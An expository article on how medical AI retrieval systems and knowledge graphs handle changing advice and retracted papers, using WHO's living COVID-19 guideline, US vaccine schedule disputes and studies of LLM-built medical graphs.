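Ordinary RAG lowered accuracy on the exam questions for six of the nine models. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did not gain even from improved RAG. Clinicians found that the system with improved RAG missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of 40 real dermatology cases, the same number as with ordinary RAG and with no retrieval.

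Strong models have more to gain from retrieval where advice has changed recently. In the stale-document study, GPT-4o without a document correctly answered all 33 questions about long-settled changes but only 76% of questions about recent changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% and 89% on the same two groups. However, a document collection is also most likely to contain outdated advice on recently changed topics.

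The medical results from that study allow a rough estimate of how many outdated documents a retrieval system can tolerate. Suppose each question comes with one document, and some share of those documents is outdated. Retrieval stops helping when that share reaches:

break-even share = (right with current document − right with no document) / (right with current document − right with outdated document)

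The table applies this to the 87 medical questions, using the prompt that told models to follow the document. It assumes that an outdated document never corrects a wrong answer. For GPT-5.5, it also assumes that the model was asked all 87 questions and would answer them all correctly with a current document.

| Model | Right with no document | Right with current document | Right with outdated document | Break-even share |
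|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 86 | 12 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55 | 87 | 8 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64 | 87 | 6 | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 87 (assumed) | 9 | 5% |

Qwen2.5-7B would benefit from retrieval even if almost half of the documents were out of date, but GPT-5.5 would lose accuracy if more than about one in 20 were. A neutral prompt would probably raise these thresholds, because models followed outdated documents less often without the instruction. The thresholds apply only to questions whose answers have changed, so an operator would need to know how current the collection is on those topics. The average for the whole collection could be high even if most documents on the few changed recommendations were out of date.

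## The WHO living guideline, and official advice that changes without new evidence

A retrieval system can give current advice only if somebody has written that advice and recorded when it took effect. WHO has done both for COVID-19 drugs since September 2020 through a living guideline. *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2025) is the fifteenth version, and its web page lists all the earlier ones with their dates.

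### From a new trial to a new recommendation

The guideline draws on living systematic reviews, which separate teams keep up to date. These teams first have to find new trials, and researchers had registered more than 5,000 trials of COVID-19 treatments by September 2022, according to WHO's *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2022), the guideline's twelfth version. A single search can miss many trials. Natarajan and colleagues describe a long COVID project in which three groups searched separately, and only about a quarter of the trials turned up in all three searches.

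A WHO steering committee decides whether there is enough evidence to justify updating a recommendation, so a new trial does not lead to an update automatically. Version 12 was prompted by a large trial of the anti-inflammatory drug baricitinib, new trials of the antiviral remdesivir, and laboratory tests suggesting that two antibody drugs no longer worked against the variants then circulating.

The review team adds the new results to a network meta-analysis, which pools trials of many drugs at once. If one trial compared drug A with usual care and another compared drug B with usual care, the analysis can estimate how A compares with B even if no trial has tested them against each other. Repeating the analysis with every update raises the risk of a significant result arising by chance. Natarajan and colleagues note that statisticians have developed stricter tests for this situation, but mostly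 for ordinary meta-analyses rather than network ones.

The methodologists then rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome on the GRADE scale. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and drops a level for each serious weakness, such as a risk of bias, inconsistent results, patients unlike those the advice is for, or too little data. For example, WHO's panel had moderate certainty that remdesivir reduces hospital admissions among high-risk outpatients, because the estimate came from only 23 events.

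Finally, a panel of clinicians, methodologists and former patients turns the evidence into a recommendation. The panel makes a strong recommendation if it believes almost all well-informed patients would make the same choice, and a conditional one if it believes a sizeable minority would choose differently. *Therapeutics for COVID-19*, a conference abstract, explains that researchers had little data on what patients want, so the organisers polled panel members on which effects they thought patients would consider important. WHO published each version as a PDF and on MAGICapp, an online platform for guidelines. The BMJ, a medical journal, also published versions until November 2023.

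### Remdesivir in four revisions

WHO's advice on remdesivir has changed direction for some patients and not for others.

| Date | Recommendation | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2020 | Conditional, against use in any COVID-19 patient | Four trials, 7,333 hospital patients |
| 22 April 2022 | Conditional, for non-severe illness with the highest risk of hospital admission | Five trials, 2,709 patients |
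| 16 September 2022 | Conditional, for severe illness; conditional, against use in critical illness | Five trials, 7,643 patients |
| 10 November 2023 | Non-severe illness: conditional, for high risk; conditional, against moderate risk; strong, against low risk | New risk groups and a new threshold for benefit |

The panel was quickest the first time. *Update to living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (2020), a notice in the BMJ, links the November 2020 advice to a preprint of WHO's Solidarity trial posted 36 days earlier, on 15 October. The April 2022 advice for outpatients came four months after a journal published the trial behind it, PINETREE. The September 2022 advice, which Pharmaceutical Technology reports was based on the final Solidarity data, came about four and a half months after those data were published. The change on ivermectin took longer still. Results from trials such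 as TOGETHER came out in 2022, but WHO kept advising that the drug be used only in clinical trials until November 2023, when it strongly recommended against using it in non-severe illness.

In September 2022 the panel divided patients into two groups and recommended remdesivir for severe illness but not for critical illness. Severe illness means low blood oxygen, signs of pneumonia or serious difficulty breathing, and critical illness means the patient would normally need life support such as a ventilator. Across both groups, the odds ratio for death with remdesivir was 0.95 (95% interval 0.84 to 1.07), which suggests little or no effect. It was 0.89 (0.78 to 1.02) for severe illness and 1.15 (0.89 to 1.51) for critical illness. Both intervals include 1, and the panel acknowledged that the difference could be due to chance, but judged it credible enough to act on. A program that used only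 the pooled result would have no reason to recommend the drug to anyone in hospital.

The 2023 revision depended less on trials. *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues, 2020), which the BMJ updated with each version of the guideline, explains that the panel had previously assumed patients would want a drug if it cut their risk of hospital admission by at least 6 percentage points. The panel lowered this threshold to 1.5 points because fewer people were becoming seriously ill and doctors had more confidence in the drugs' safety. It also lowered its estimates of patients' risk.

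The effect of these changes can be calculated from the odds ratio for hospital admission in the 2022 version, 0.25:

risk with drug = (0.25 × odds without drug) / (1 + 0.25 × odds without drug)

The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk.

| Risk of admission without the drug | Admissions prevented per 1,000 patients | Meets the old threshold of 60 | Meets the new threshold of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
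| 10% (highest risk, 2022) | 73 | Yes | Yes |
| 6% (high risk, 2023) | 44 | No | Yes |
| 3% (moderate risk, 2023) | 22 | No | Yes |
| 0.5% (low risk, 2023) | 4 | No | No |

If the panel had updated the risk estimates but kept the old threshold, even the high-risk group would have fallen short of it. Remdesivir meets the new threshold for patients at moderate risk, but the panel still advised against it for them, partly because it requires three days of infusions, while another antiviral, nirmatrelvir-ritonavir, comes as tablets.

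Advice can also change when the old trials are still correct. In September 2022 WHO replaced its conditional recommendations for the antibody drugs sotrovimab and casirivimab-imdevimab with strong recommendations against them. There had been no new clinical trial, but laboratory tests showed that the drugs had lost much of their ability to neutralise the new variants, and the panel concluded that the trial results no longer applied. A system that ranked evidence by study design would put the old trials above the laboratory tests and recommend the wrong treatment.

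### What the record holds

Each WHO recommendation comes with structured information. This is part of the record for remdesivir in outpatients, from the 2022 version:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | Non-severe COVID-19, highest risk of hospital admission |
| Treatment | Remdesivir, one infusion a day for three days |
| Comparison | No remdesivir |
| Outcome | Hospital admission |
| Effect | 27 admissions per 1,000 patients instead of 100 |
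| Evidence | One trial, 562 patients |
| Certainty | Moderate |
| Strength | Conditional, in favour |
| Date | 22 April 2022 |

The certainty of the evidence for remdesivir is low for deaths and very low for the need for a ventilator, so a chatbot that described the drug's benefits as "moderate certainty" would be right about only some of them.

MAGICapp stores this information for each recommendation and gives each one its own web address. The main standard for sharing such records between computer systems is CPG-on-FHIR, which extends FHIR, the standard hospitals use to exchange patient data, to cover guidelines. Few guidelines are available in this form. In *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates*, Borchert, Wullenweber and colleagues (2025) write that most guidelines lack structured data on individual recommendations and exist mainly as PDFs. They add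 that the data in MAGICapp require considerable manual work.

The PDF of WHO's guideline is much harder for software to use. Converting the 2022 version to plain text breaks up its tables, and in one case leaves "Mechanical" on one page and "ventilation" on the next. The summary also lists moderate certainty for remdesivir's effect on deaths in severe illness, while the remdesivir chapter lists low certainty. A retrieval system that indexes passages separately could return either rating.

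The BMJ kept one DOI for all versions of the guideline, and the article still has a publication date of 4 September 2020, although its text is from November 2023. A newest-first ranking that used this date would treat the advice as three years older than it is. Agarwal and colleagues originally told readers to expect further updates in the journal. They later changed the abstract of *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19 (2020-2023)* to explain that the November 2023 version was the last one there and that WHO would continue the guideline elsewhere. Readers of copies made before this change would still expect another update in the journal.

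WHO set version 12 to expire after two years, in September 2024, unless updated. Version 13 replaced it after four months. But the advice on remdesivir for severe illness carried over unchanged into version 14, so neither date shows when that recommendation stopped applying. Software needs a validity period for each recommendation, with an end date that can be recorded only once the recommendation stops applying.

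### The cost of keeping it up

The 2023 version in the BMJ has 85 authors, including six patient partners. The Gates Foundation, Norway's public health directorate and Germany paid for the guideline, and MAGIC, the foundation behind MAGICapp, contributed some of its work for free. Agarwal and colleagues give no total cost. Natarajan and colleagues cite a study of pilot living reviews in which authors spent 5 minutes to 32 hours a month on the work and screened 3 to 300 papers.

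Many teams could not keep their living reviews up to date. Cochrane started 25 living reviews on COVID-19, but it never updated just over half of them and updated only four of them more than once. In a survey of 76 living reviews, 42% of those with a planned schedule had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update. None had a notice telling readers that the authors had stopped. The word "living" in a title is therefore poor evidence that a review is current.

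Guideline programmes have also slowed down or closed. WHO published 13 updates in the guideline's first 38 months, about one every three months, but the next came 21 months later, in August 2025. The US National Institutes of Health shut down its COVID-19 treatment guidelines in August 2024. Others continued for longer. BMJ Best Practice, a reference service for doctors, cites May 2025 editions from England's guideline institute, NICE, and the Infectious Diseases Society of America. An operator who built a tool on a national guideline in 2021 may therefore be relying on one that will never be updated again, and refreshing the tool on a schedule would not reveal this.

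### Language models in guideline upkeep

Automation could reduce this workload. Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, tested whether language models could predict a guideline update. In August 2025 they gave the 2021 edition of a German guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer, to two models with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high. They asked the models to find new evidence and propose changes. The models could not have copied the official revision, because it came out that October and its drafts had been confidential.

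The researchers found 30 substantive changes in the official revision. They gave a model one point for each change it fully predicted and half a point for each it partly predicted. The OpenAI model fully predicted 11 and partly predicted 2, for a score of 12 out of 30, or 40%. Gemini scored 36.7%. Both did well on new disease classifications and poorly on diagnostics, and neither predicted any of the four changes to radiotherapy.

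The drafts also contained errors that a busy editor could miss. The OpenAI model invented 12 studies. Both models overstated evidence and treated drugs approved in the United States or Japan as standard care in Germany. In the first half of the OpenAI model's draft, 11 of 13 figures for trial results were correct, compared with 5 of 13 in the second half, though these samples are small. The same model did far better on a narrower task. When the researchers gave it the names of 80 cancer studies and asked for ten facts about each, such as the number of patients and the main result, it scored 99.2%. Gemini scored 94.8% with web search and 82.3% without it.

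The models were also useful for proofreading. Gemini checked 28 recently updated guidelines for errors, and the OpenAI model reviewed its findings. They found a median of 16.5 language errors per guideline and a few errors that mattered to patients, including a mistake in the formula for a leukaemia risk score that could make a high-risk patient appear low-risk. Each check cost less than 50 cents and took 10 to 15 minutes of a person's time. Nobody searched the guidelines for errors that the models had missed, so the share they caught is unknown.

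Both models are from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The test was also harder than routine updating, because the German committee had rewritten most of the guideline after four years. Updating a living guideline involves smaller changes, often prompted by a single trial, and is closer to the task the models did well. Knauer and colleagues call for a test on living guidelines.

Borchert and colleagues automated an earlier step, finding the trials that should trigger an update. German cancer guidelines took an average of 1.7 years to recommend a new treatment after a large late-stage trial was published, and 3 years if the recommendation relied on earlier-stage trials. Their search tool uses smaller language models to extract the patients and treatments from each abstract, then filters trials by criteria such as phase and whether the guideline already mentions the treatment.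 They tested it on two guideline updates for which people had already screened the literature.

| Guideline and filter | Relevant trials found | Share of judged results that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Oesophageal cancer, all randomised trials | 31 of 35 | 18% |
| Oesophageal cancer, phase III or later | 20 of 35 | 36% |
| Hodgkin lymphoma, all randomised trials | 40 of 40 | 73% |
| Hodgkin lymphoma, phase III or later | 24 of 40 | 86% |
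| Hodgkin lymphoma, strictest filters | 10 of 40 | 100% |

The strictest filters returned nothing irrelevant but missed three-quarters of the relevant trials, which is acceptable for an early warning but not for a full review. The tool also found six potentially relevant trials that the original human search on oesophageal cancer had missed because its search terms did not include the drugs they tested.

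In these studies, people still judged the evidence, decided how strongly to recommend a treatment and adapted the advice to local rules. *Closing the Guideline Gap* (Reddy, Danford and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for living guidelines in cardiology, would also leave these decisions to people. Software would monitor the literature and draft evidence tables for a panel to review. The paper warns that the software must not trigger an update for every new low-certainty study.

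### The US vaccine advice

The WHO panel published its reasons when it changed its advice, including when the reason was a new threshold. Two recent changes to US vaccine advice were not based on any major new study of the vaccines, and they have left doctors with competing official advice.

On 19 November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The page had stated that vaccines do not cause autism, but the agency now told readers that this claim was not based on evidence, because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines contribute to autism. It kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and a note explaining that the heading remained because of an agreement with a senator. Software that indexed the heading and the text separately would store conflicting answers from the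 same page.

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for US children's doctors, and many other medical organisations objected that large studies in several countries had found no link. The agency's argument also sets a standard no medicine could meet, because a study can show that any effect is very small but cannot rule out every possible effect. Under GRADE, a panel can avoid this problem by stating with high certainty that a treatment makes little or no difference.

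On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating all children from 17 to 11. For others, including rotavirus, hepatitis B and influenza, it limited its recommendation to high-risk children or left the decision to parents and their doctors. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC, said that comparable countries such as Denmark recommend fewer vaccines and that a shorter list would help restore public trust. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) replied that Denmark has a different health system and different disease risks, and that the evidence for the vaccines had not changed. On 26 January the AAP published its own schedule covering 18 diseases.

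States set the vaccination requirements for schools, and many chose not to follow the new federal schedule. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii, which had already formed an alliance to issue joint vaccine advice, backed the academy's recommendations. The advice a family receives can therefore depend on which state they live in.

The academy, the American Public Health Association (APHA) and other groups sued over the schedule and over Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s replacement of the members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, arguing that the department had broken the law on how agencies make decisions. In March 2026 a federal district court issued a preliminary injunction against the changes, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). The administration appealed in May, as Techdirt's *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP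 Court Ruling* (2026) reports. In August President Trump signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children and asking parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*.

The appeal court heard the case on 6 October, while the block on the advisory committee appointments was still in force. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that a government lawyer argued the ruling was preventing the committee from meeting. One judge could not tell what legal authority the lower court had relied on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

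### Newest, most official or best evidenced

If a parent asks an AI system whether a healthy child should follow the longer or the shorter list of vaccines, the answer depends on when the parent asks and on the rule the system uses to choose between documents.

| Rule | Answer in February 2026 | Answer in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest document | Longer list (academy, 26 January) | Shorter list (executive order, August) |
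| Most official source | Shorter list (CDC, 5 January) | Unclear: a court has halted the CDC's schedule, but the president recommends fewer vaccines |
| Best evidence | Longer list | Longer list |

The newest-document rule gives both answers within nine months, for reasons unrelated to the vaccines. The official-source rule works well for most of the drugs in WHO's guideline, where the official body also assessed the evidence. It fails here because the official sources conflict, and a system would need to take into account the court order as well as the schedules. Someone could fix this case by choosing which source the system uses, but that person would be making the medical judgement.

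The best-evidence rule gives the same answer both times, but it has limits. Trials can show that a rotavirus vaccine prevents illness, but not how much illness a vaccine should prevent before a country recommends it for every child. Denmark and the United States can reasonably set different thresholds, just as WHO's panel changed its threshold for remdesivir. When official advice changes, the useful question is whether the body responsible gave its reasons and assessed the evidence in a way that others can check.

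A good answer also depends on what the parent wants to know. If the parent asks what the CDC recommends, a system should use the official source, even when the CDC's advice is poorly supported. It should rely on the evidence when the parent asks whether the vaccine is safe and useful. A system could answer both questions by giving the academy's advice and its basis, then explaining that federal advice has changed and is before the courts.

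No published test appears to examine how chatbots handle this split. The stale-document experiments suggest that a model prompted to follow the document it receives would probably adopt the CDC's text on autism, even if it had answered correctly without it. Benchmarks that count the latest guideline as correct would not detect this. A direct test would give a model the same vaccine questions with the CDC's page, the academy's schedule, both or neither, and record whether its answers mentioned the disagreement.

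## Knowledge graphs that record when a medical claim holds

Large models handled changed advice much better when the prompt stated when the old advice ended. A system can supply that date only if somebody has stored it. The document's date is not enough, because recommendations in one guideline can end at different times. A knowledge graph stores individual claims, called triples, as linked items with their sources, such as "remdesivir – treats – COVID-19". Each triple can also include dates.

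### How MedKGent builds its graph

In *MedKGent*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one of the largest medical graphs made with a language model. They processed 10,014,314 PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2023, day by day in order of publication. Two programs, which they call agents, built the graph, both using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

The Extractor Agent finds the claims in the abstract. First, a separate tool marks genes, diseases, chemicals and three other kinds of item and gives each a standard identifier, so that two names for one drug lead to the same entry. The language model then picks a relation for each pair of items from a list of 12, including "treat", "cause", "prevent" and the vague "associate".

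To estimate confidence, the agent runs the same prompt 50 times with some randomness. A claim that appears in 45 of the 50 outputs scores 0.9. The agent discards claims that score below 0.6 and attaches the abstract's PubMed number and publication date to the rest.

The Constructor Agent adds each new claim to the graph. If the claim is already there, the agent raises its score:

new score = 1 − (1 − old score) × (1 − score from the new abstract)

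A claim that scored 0.7 in one abstract and 0.9 in another gets a combined score of 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.97. The agent also adds the new PubMed number to the claim's list of sources and changes the claim's date to that of the newer abstract.

Sometimes a new abstract gives a different relation between two items that the graph already links. The graph allows only one relation per pair, so a language model uses the scores and dates of both claims to choose one. If it chooses the new claim, the old one is removed from the graph.

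The agents extracted 8,922,152 claims from about 3.5 million abstracts, and merging reduced these to 2,971,384 claims about 156,275 items. To check the extraction, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 rated 83,438 claims against their abstracts and judged 85.4% and 88.1% valid, respectively. Two human experts rated 2,767 claims, and each judged more than 86% valid. Claims rated "likely correct" counted as valid, and the ratings measured whether a claim matched its abstract, not whether the study was sound.

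### Why a retraction would not reach it

Zhang and colleagues never mention retractions in their paper, and their system's design would miss them. The agents read only abstracts, but PubMed marks the NEJM's Surgisphere paper as retracted in a label outside the abstract, and PubMed's record of the retraction notice has no abstract. That label had been in place for years when the researchers collected their data, after the end of 2023, but they describe no step that reads it.

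The scoring formula makes this worse, because a claim's score can rise but never fall. Four abstracts that each score the minimum of 0.6 bring a claim's score to 0.97, even if all four repeat the same discredited study. Repetition can also make a claim look more recent. If a 2023 abstract restates a finding from a paper that its journal retracted in 2020, the graph dates the claim to 2023.

A developer could reverse the arithmetic. Removing the abstract that scored 0.9 from the example above gives 1 − (0.03 / 0.1) = 0.7, the score before that abstract was added. But this requires each abstract's own score, and the paper describes only a combined score for each claim. It also fails for a claim that appeared in all 50 outputs, because the claim then scores 1 and its score without the removed abstract can't be recovered.

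Another problem is that the list of relations has no entry for "does not treat", so the graph cannot directly record the main result of the hydroxychloroquine trials. At best, the model might label such a trial "associate", which does not indicate whether the drug works.

### What exam questions can show

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the graph helps five language models answer multiple-choice questions from seven medical datasets. For each question, the system collected the graph's claims linked to the items in the question, and the model chose the five most relevant. Every model did better with the graph than without it on every dataset, and better than with SemMedDB, an older database of claims from PubMed. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy rose from 59.9% to 68.3%.

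These results show that the graph contains useful medical facts, but not that it is current. Each exam question has one fixed answer, and most are about settled medicine, so a graph last updated in 2020 might score just as well. The researchers did not test a version without dates. The format they print for the five chosen claims includes each claim's two items and their relation but no date or score, so the answering model apparently never saw either.

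A better test would be to use questions whose answers changed on a known date, as TempoMed-Bench does for models without a graph. Another would be to search the graph for claims whose only source is a retracted paper.

### Graphs that search, keep both sides or wait for approval

*Adaptive Knowledge Graphs Enhance Medical Question Answering* (Rezaei, Saadati Fard and colleagues, 2025) describes AMG-RAG, a system that starts from the question instead of the literature. GPT-4o mini picks out the medical terms in the question, a search tool looks each one up in PubMed or a wiki, and the model infers how the terms are related. It rates each relationship from 1 to 10 for how directly the two terms are connected, not for the evidence behind it. The system multiplies the scores along a chain of relationships, so distant connections count for less.

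The system answered 73.9% of licensing-exam questions correctly when it searched PubMed, 70.6% when it searched the wiki and 67.2% with no search. Rezaei and colleagues also report better results on neurology and genetics, which they call rapidly changing fields. But those questions come from the same kind of fixed exam, so the comparison cannot show whether the system's answers reflect recent changes. Their method does not check for retractions, and they had not yet given the system structured access to treatment guidelines.

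The times recorded in a graph can also describe the course of a disease rather than when a claim was current. *ChronoMedKG* (Ahmed, Firoozbakht and colleagues, 2026) records the age or stage of disease at which a symptom appears, for 460,497 claims. Its credibility score has six parts, one of which is whether the journal has retracted the source, but that part and the one for citations are still empty. Once the retraction data are added, a retraction will usually remove a claim's only support, because only 1.6% of the claims have more than one source.

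*A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes a system covering traditional Chinese remedies for children with flu. The system draws on 142 publications, divided into 1,294 passages, and is much smaller than MedKGent. A language model extracted the claims and people checked them. Where two publications disagree about a dose, the graph keeps both statements with their sources, whereas MedKGent would have to choose between conflicting relations.

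Three specialists scored 80 pairs of answers without knowing which system had written which. Average accuracy was 3.05 out of 5 with the graph and 2.02 for the same model without it. Among the 78 pairs they could classify, 11 answers without the graph contained an unsupported statement, and none with it did. The researchers wrote the questions from the same publications they used to build the graph, so scores would probably be lower on questions from other sources.

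Li and colleagues also designed an update procedure, but report no test of it. Software would compare each incoming claim with the graph and label it new, unchanged, modified or conflicting, and a person would check the result. Every claim would have a validity period and a link to any claim that replaced it. Old claims would become inactive but stay in the graph. Each update would produce a numbered version with a list of changes, so that staff could return to an earlier version.

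*Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system, not yet built, that would quarantine promising new evidence before using it. Software would find new trials, guidelines and safety notices, sort them by the patients they concern, and grade their certainty. While evidence was in quarantine, the system could describe it as emerging but not base a recommendation on it. A group of heart specialists, pharmacists and experts in methods and data would decide whether to approve, restrict or reject it.

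| Design | Dates on each claim | Conflicting or replaced claims | Built and tested | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedKGent | Newest supporting abstract | Model keeps one | Graph and exam questions | Full-text papers |
| AMG-RAG | None described | No rule described | Graph, search and exam questions | Structured access to guidelines |
| ChronoMedKG | Patient's age or disease stage; publication year | Software detects conflicts | Graph, comparison with other databases, questions | Retraction and citation signals |
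| Influenza system | Validity period (planned) | Keeps both, with sources | Graph and 80 questions | Updating, versions and rollback |
| Heart-failure proposal | Date of each approved change (planned) | Shows active advice beside emerging evidence | Nothing | Everything, including quarantine |

Quarantine would have worked well against the Surgisphere study, which was retracted after 13 days, because a group that met once a month would probably not have approved it by then. Quarantine would have done less against the Egyptian ivermectin preprint, which was withdrawn after eight months, and almost nothing against the Marseille paper, which was retracted after nearly five years.

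### COVID-19 graphs that lost their source

Developers built several self-updating graphs during the pandemic. *CovidGraph* linked papers, patents, clinical trials and gene data. In November 2021 it had about 36 million items and 60 million links and was still growing. CovidPubGraph had about 268 million triples and, according to Pestryakova, Vollmers and colleagues (2022), was updated every two weeks. Both took their papers from CORD-19.

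The Allen Institute stopped updating CORD-19 in June 2022, shortly before the article by Pestryakova and colleagues came out on 8 July. Once the updates stopped, neither graph could receive new papers unless its developers found another source. In 2024, *Searching COVID-19 Clinical Research Using Graph Queries* still called CovidPubGraph comprehensive and updated. A graph built from CORD-19's main table alone would have lacked retractions even while the updates were running.

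### The Lancet claim as a record

None of the tested graphs has all the fields needed to handle the Surgisphere study in the Lancet. The table shows what a record with those fields could look like on the day after publication and after results from the later trials came out.

| Field | 23 May 2020 | After 17 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Hospital patients with COVID-19 who took hydroxychloroquine alone died at 1.34 times the rate of comparable untreated patients (interval 1.22 to 1.46) | Unchanged |
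| Source | Lancet paper, with its DOI | Lancet paper and retraction notice, with both DOIs |
| Source status | Published | Expression of concern, early June 2020; retracted, 4 June 2020 |
| Valid from | 22 May 2020 | 22 May 2020 |
| Valid to | Empty | 4 June 2020 |
| Replaced by | Empty | WHO's conclusion of 17 June that the drug did not reduce deaths in hospital patients |
| Rests on | Surgisphere's patient database | Surgisphere's patient database, which nobody could verify |

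The "replaced by" field would have stayed empty for 13 days after the retraction, because withdrawing the study did not answer the medical question. A system that required a replacement before closing a claim would have kept using the study during that time.

The FDA's emergency authorisation of hydroxychloroquine was in force until the agency revoked it, so a system can still report it as valid for that period. For the Lancet claim, the validity dates show only how long the journal stood behind it. Nobody could verify the data at any time, so a system should not report that hydroxychloroquine raised deaths "until 4 June". Software can use the source status to tell the two cases apart.

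A developer might also store the date the system itself changed the record. If the operator processed a retraction on 10 June, an investigator could then see that the system was still relying on the retracted paper on 8 June.

### What to do when the retraction arrives

1. Compare the identifiers of every source in the graph with the current retraction list. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) used the copy that Crossref distributed on 30 October 2026, which had 73,519 records and, after the removal of other notices and duplicates, 62,735 retracted papers. The software must therefore check the type of each record.
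2. Save a numbered version of the graph with the date and the reason for the change.
3. Mark the Lancet paper as retracted, add the notice, and enter an end date for every claim taken directly from the paper, including those about heart rhythm and added antibiotics. Keep the records, but leave them out of ordinary searches.
4. Search the "rests on" field for other claims that use Surgisphere's data. This would find the NEJM paper on blood-pressure drugs and the ivermectin preprint, which never had a retraction notice. Mark these claims as under question until a person has looked at them.
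5. Find every claim that lists the paper as evidence and check whether it has enough support without it. If not, mark it inactive.
6. Repeat step 5 for claims that rely on the ones just marked inactive, and continue until nothing else changes.
7. Send pooled estimates, summaries and recommendations to a person, who recalculates, rewrites or closes them and fills in "replaced by" where there is a replacement.
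8. Publish the new version and ask the system whether hydroxychloroquine raises the risk of death in hospital patients. If the answer mentions the study, it should also mention the retraction.

Rollback is useful if an update goes wrong, for example if the software marks the wrong paper. It is a poor way to reinstate a single claim, because returning to an old version also undoes every later correction. Staff can instead give the claim a second validity period, as they would have needed to when WHO restarted the hydroxychloroquine arm of its trial.

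### Finding the claims that depend on a retracted paper

Steps 5 and 6 are the hardest to automate. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) tested them on a graph that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet built from 300 cancer abstracts, 61 of them from papers that journals had retracted. Of the graph's 24,381 entries, 2,784 were claims from the abstracts and 21,373 were further links that software inferred from those claims by fixed rules. The rest were 165 decisions that two names meant the same thing and 59 summaries.

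Choudhary ran 300 searches and counted how many returned at least one unsupported entry in the first ten results. The share was 32.2% before any cleanup. Deleting only the claims taken directly from the retracted papers, as existing systems do, reduced it to 28.0%. The inferred links and summaries remained, and they did not mention the retracted papers.

The remedy is to make the model list its evidence when it creates each entry. Choudhary calls the list a receipt. It contains one or more sets of evidence, and each set should be enough on its own. If *D* is the withdrawn evidence and *S*₁ to *S*ₘ are the sets, the rule is:

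keep the entry if at least one set *S*ᵢ has nothing in common with *D*

The table shows how the rule would apply to three claims about hydroxychloroquine if the Lancet retraction reached a graph only after the trial results came out. The review in the last row is invented.

| Claim | Sets of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The drug raises deaths in hospital patients | {Lancet paper} | Inactive |
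| The drug does not reduce deaths in hospital patients | {Lancet paper}, {RECOVERY}, {Solidarity} | Stays, without the Lancet paper |
| Pooled estimate from a review | {Lancet paper, study A, study B} | Inactive until a person recalculates it |

The pooled estimate loses its only set even though two of its three studies are sound, so step 7 sends such claims to a person.

Applying the rule took at most 21 milliseconds and did not require using the model again. It reduced the share of searches with unsupported results from 28.0% to 0.8%, or to 0.4% when every affected summary was also deleted. The searches still found 99.9% of the results they should have found.

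Receipts are only the model's own account of its evidence, so Choudhary checked them by removing the withdrawn evidence and asking the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. The receipts for matching names agreed with this check in 13 of 19 clear cases. The receipts for summaries agreed in 2 of 6, and the other four summaries were kept when they should have been removed. When the model instead gave a separate receipt for each sentence of a summary, the receipts agreed with the check in all 61 clear cases.

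Rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers would change thousands of unrelated entries, because a language model does not produce the same graph twice. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 entries, while removing the 61 papers changed only 6,248. An operator who rebuilt the graph could not tell which differences came from the retractions.

The experiment was small, and a fifth of its papers were retracted, compared with well under 1% of the literature. The check also relied on the model's judgement, and no person has yet verified whether the remaining papers support the entries that were kept.

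People have done this work by hand for Reactome, a curated database of biological pathways. *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* reports that scripts found 62 retracted papers among its 39,806 references. Staff reviewed the 90 affected reactions, revised 66, removed 18 and left 6 unchanged. They also revised 108 written descriptions. Deleting all 90 reactions automatically would have lost the 72 that staff kept. The retractions did limited damage partly because Reactome cites only a few authoritative papers for each process and, where possible, relies on at least two independent experts.

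### Errors, lost context and delay

The most basic objection to medical graphs is that they contain extraction errors. If 12% to 15% of MedKGent's final claims are invalid, as the two models' ratings of the extracted claims suggest, about 350,000 to 430,000 claims in the graph are wrong. ChronoMedKG required at least two models to agree on each claim, but 7.3% of the diseases that its developers compared with a reference database still had a genuinely wrong age of onset. Errors also affect updating, because a claim that lists the wrong source will still be treated as valid when its real source is retracted or disproven.

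Keeping a quality score on each claim can limit the damage from unreliable claims. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, scored claims from Chinese diabetes guidelines on how well they fitted the graph's rules and how well the text supported them. They used the scores to choose evidence and to tell the answering model how far to trust it. This cut the share of answers that left out required knowledge from 16.3% to 5.3%, and the share of conflicting answers from 16.3% to 2.7%.

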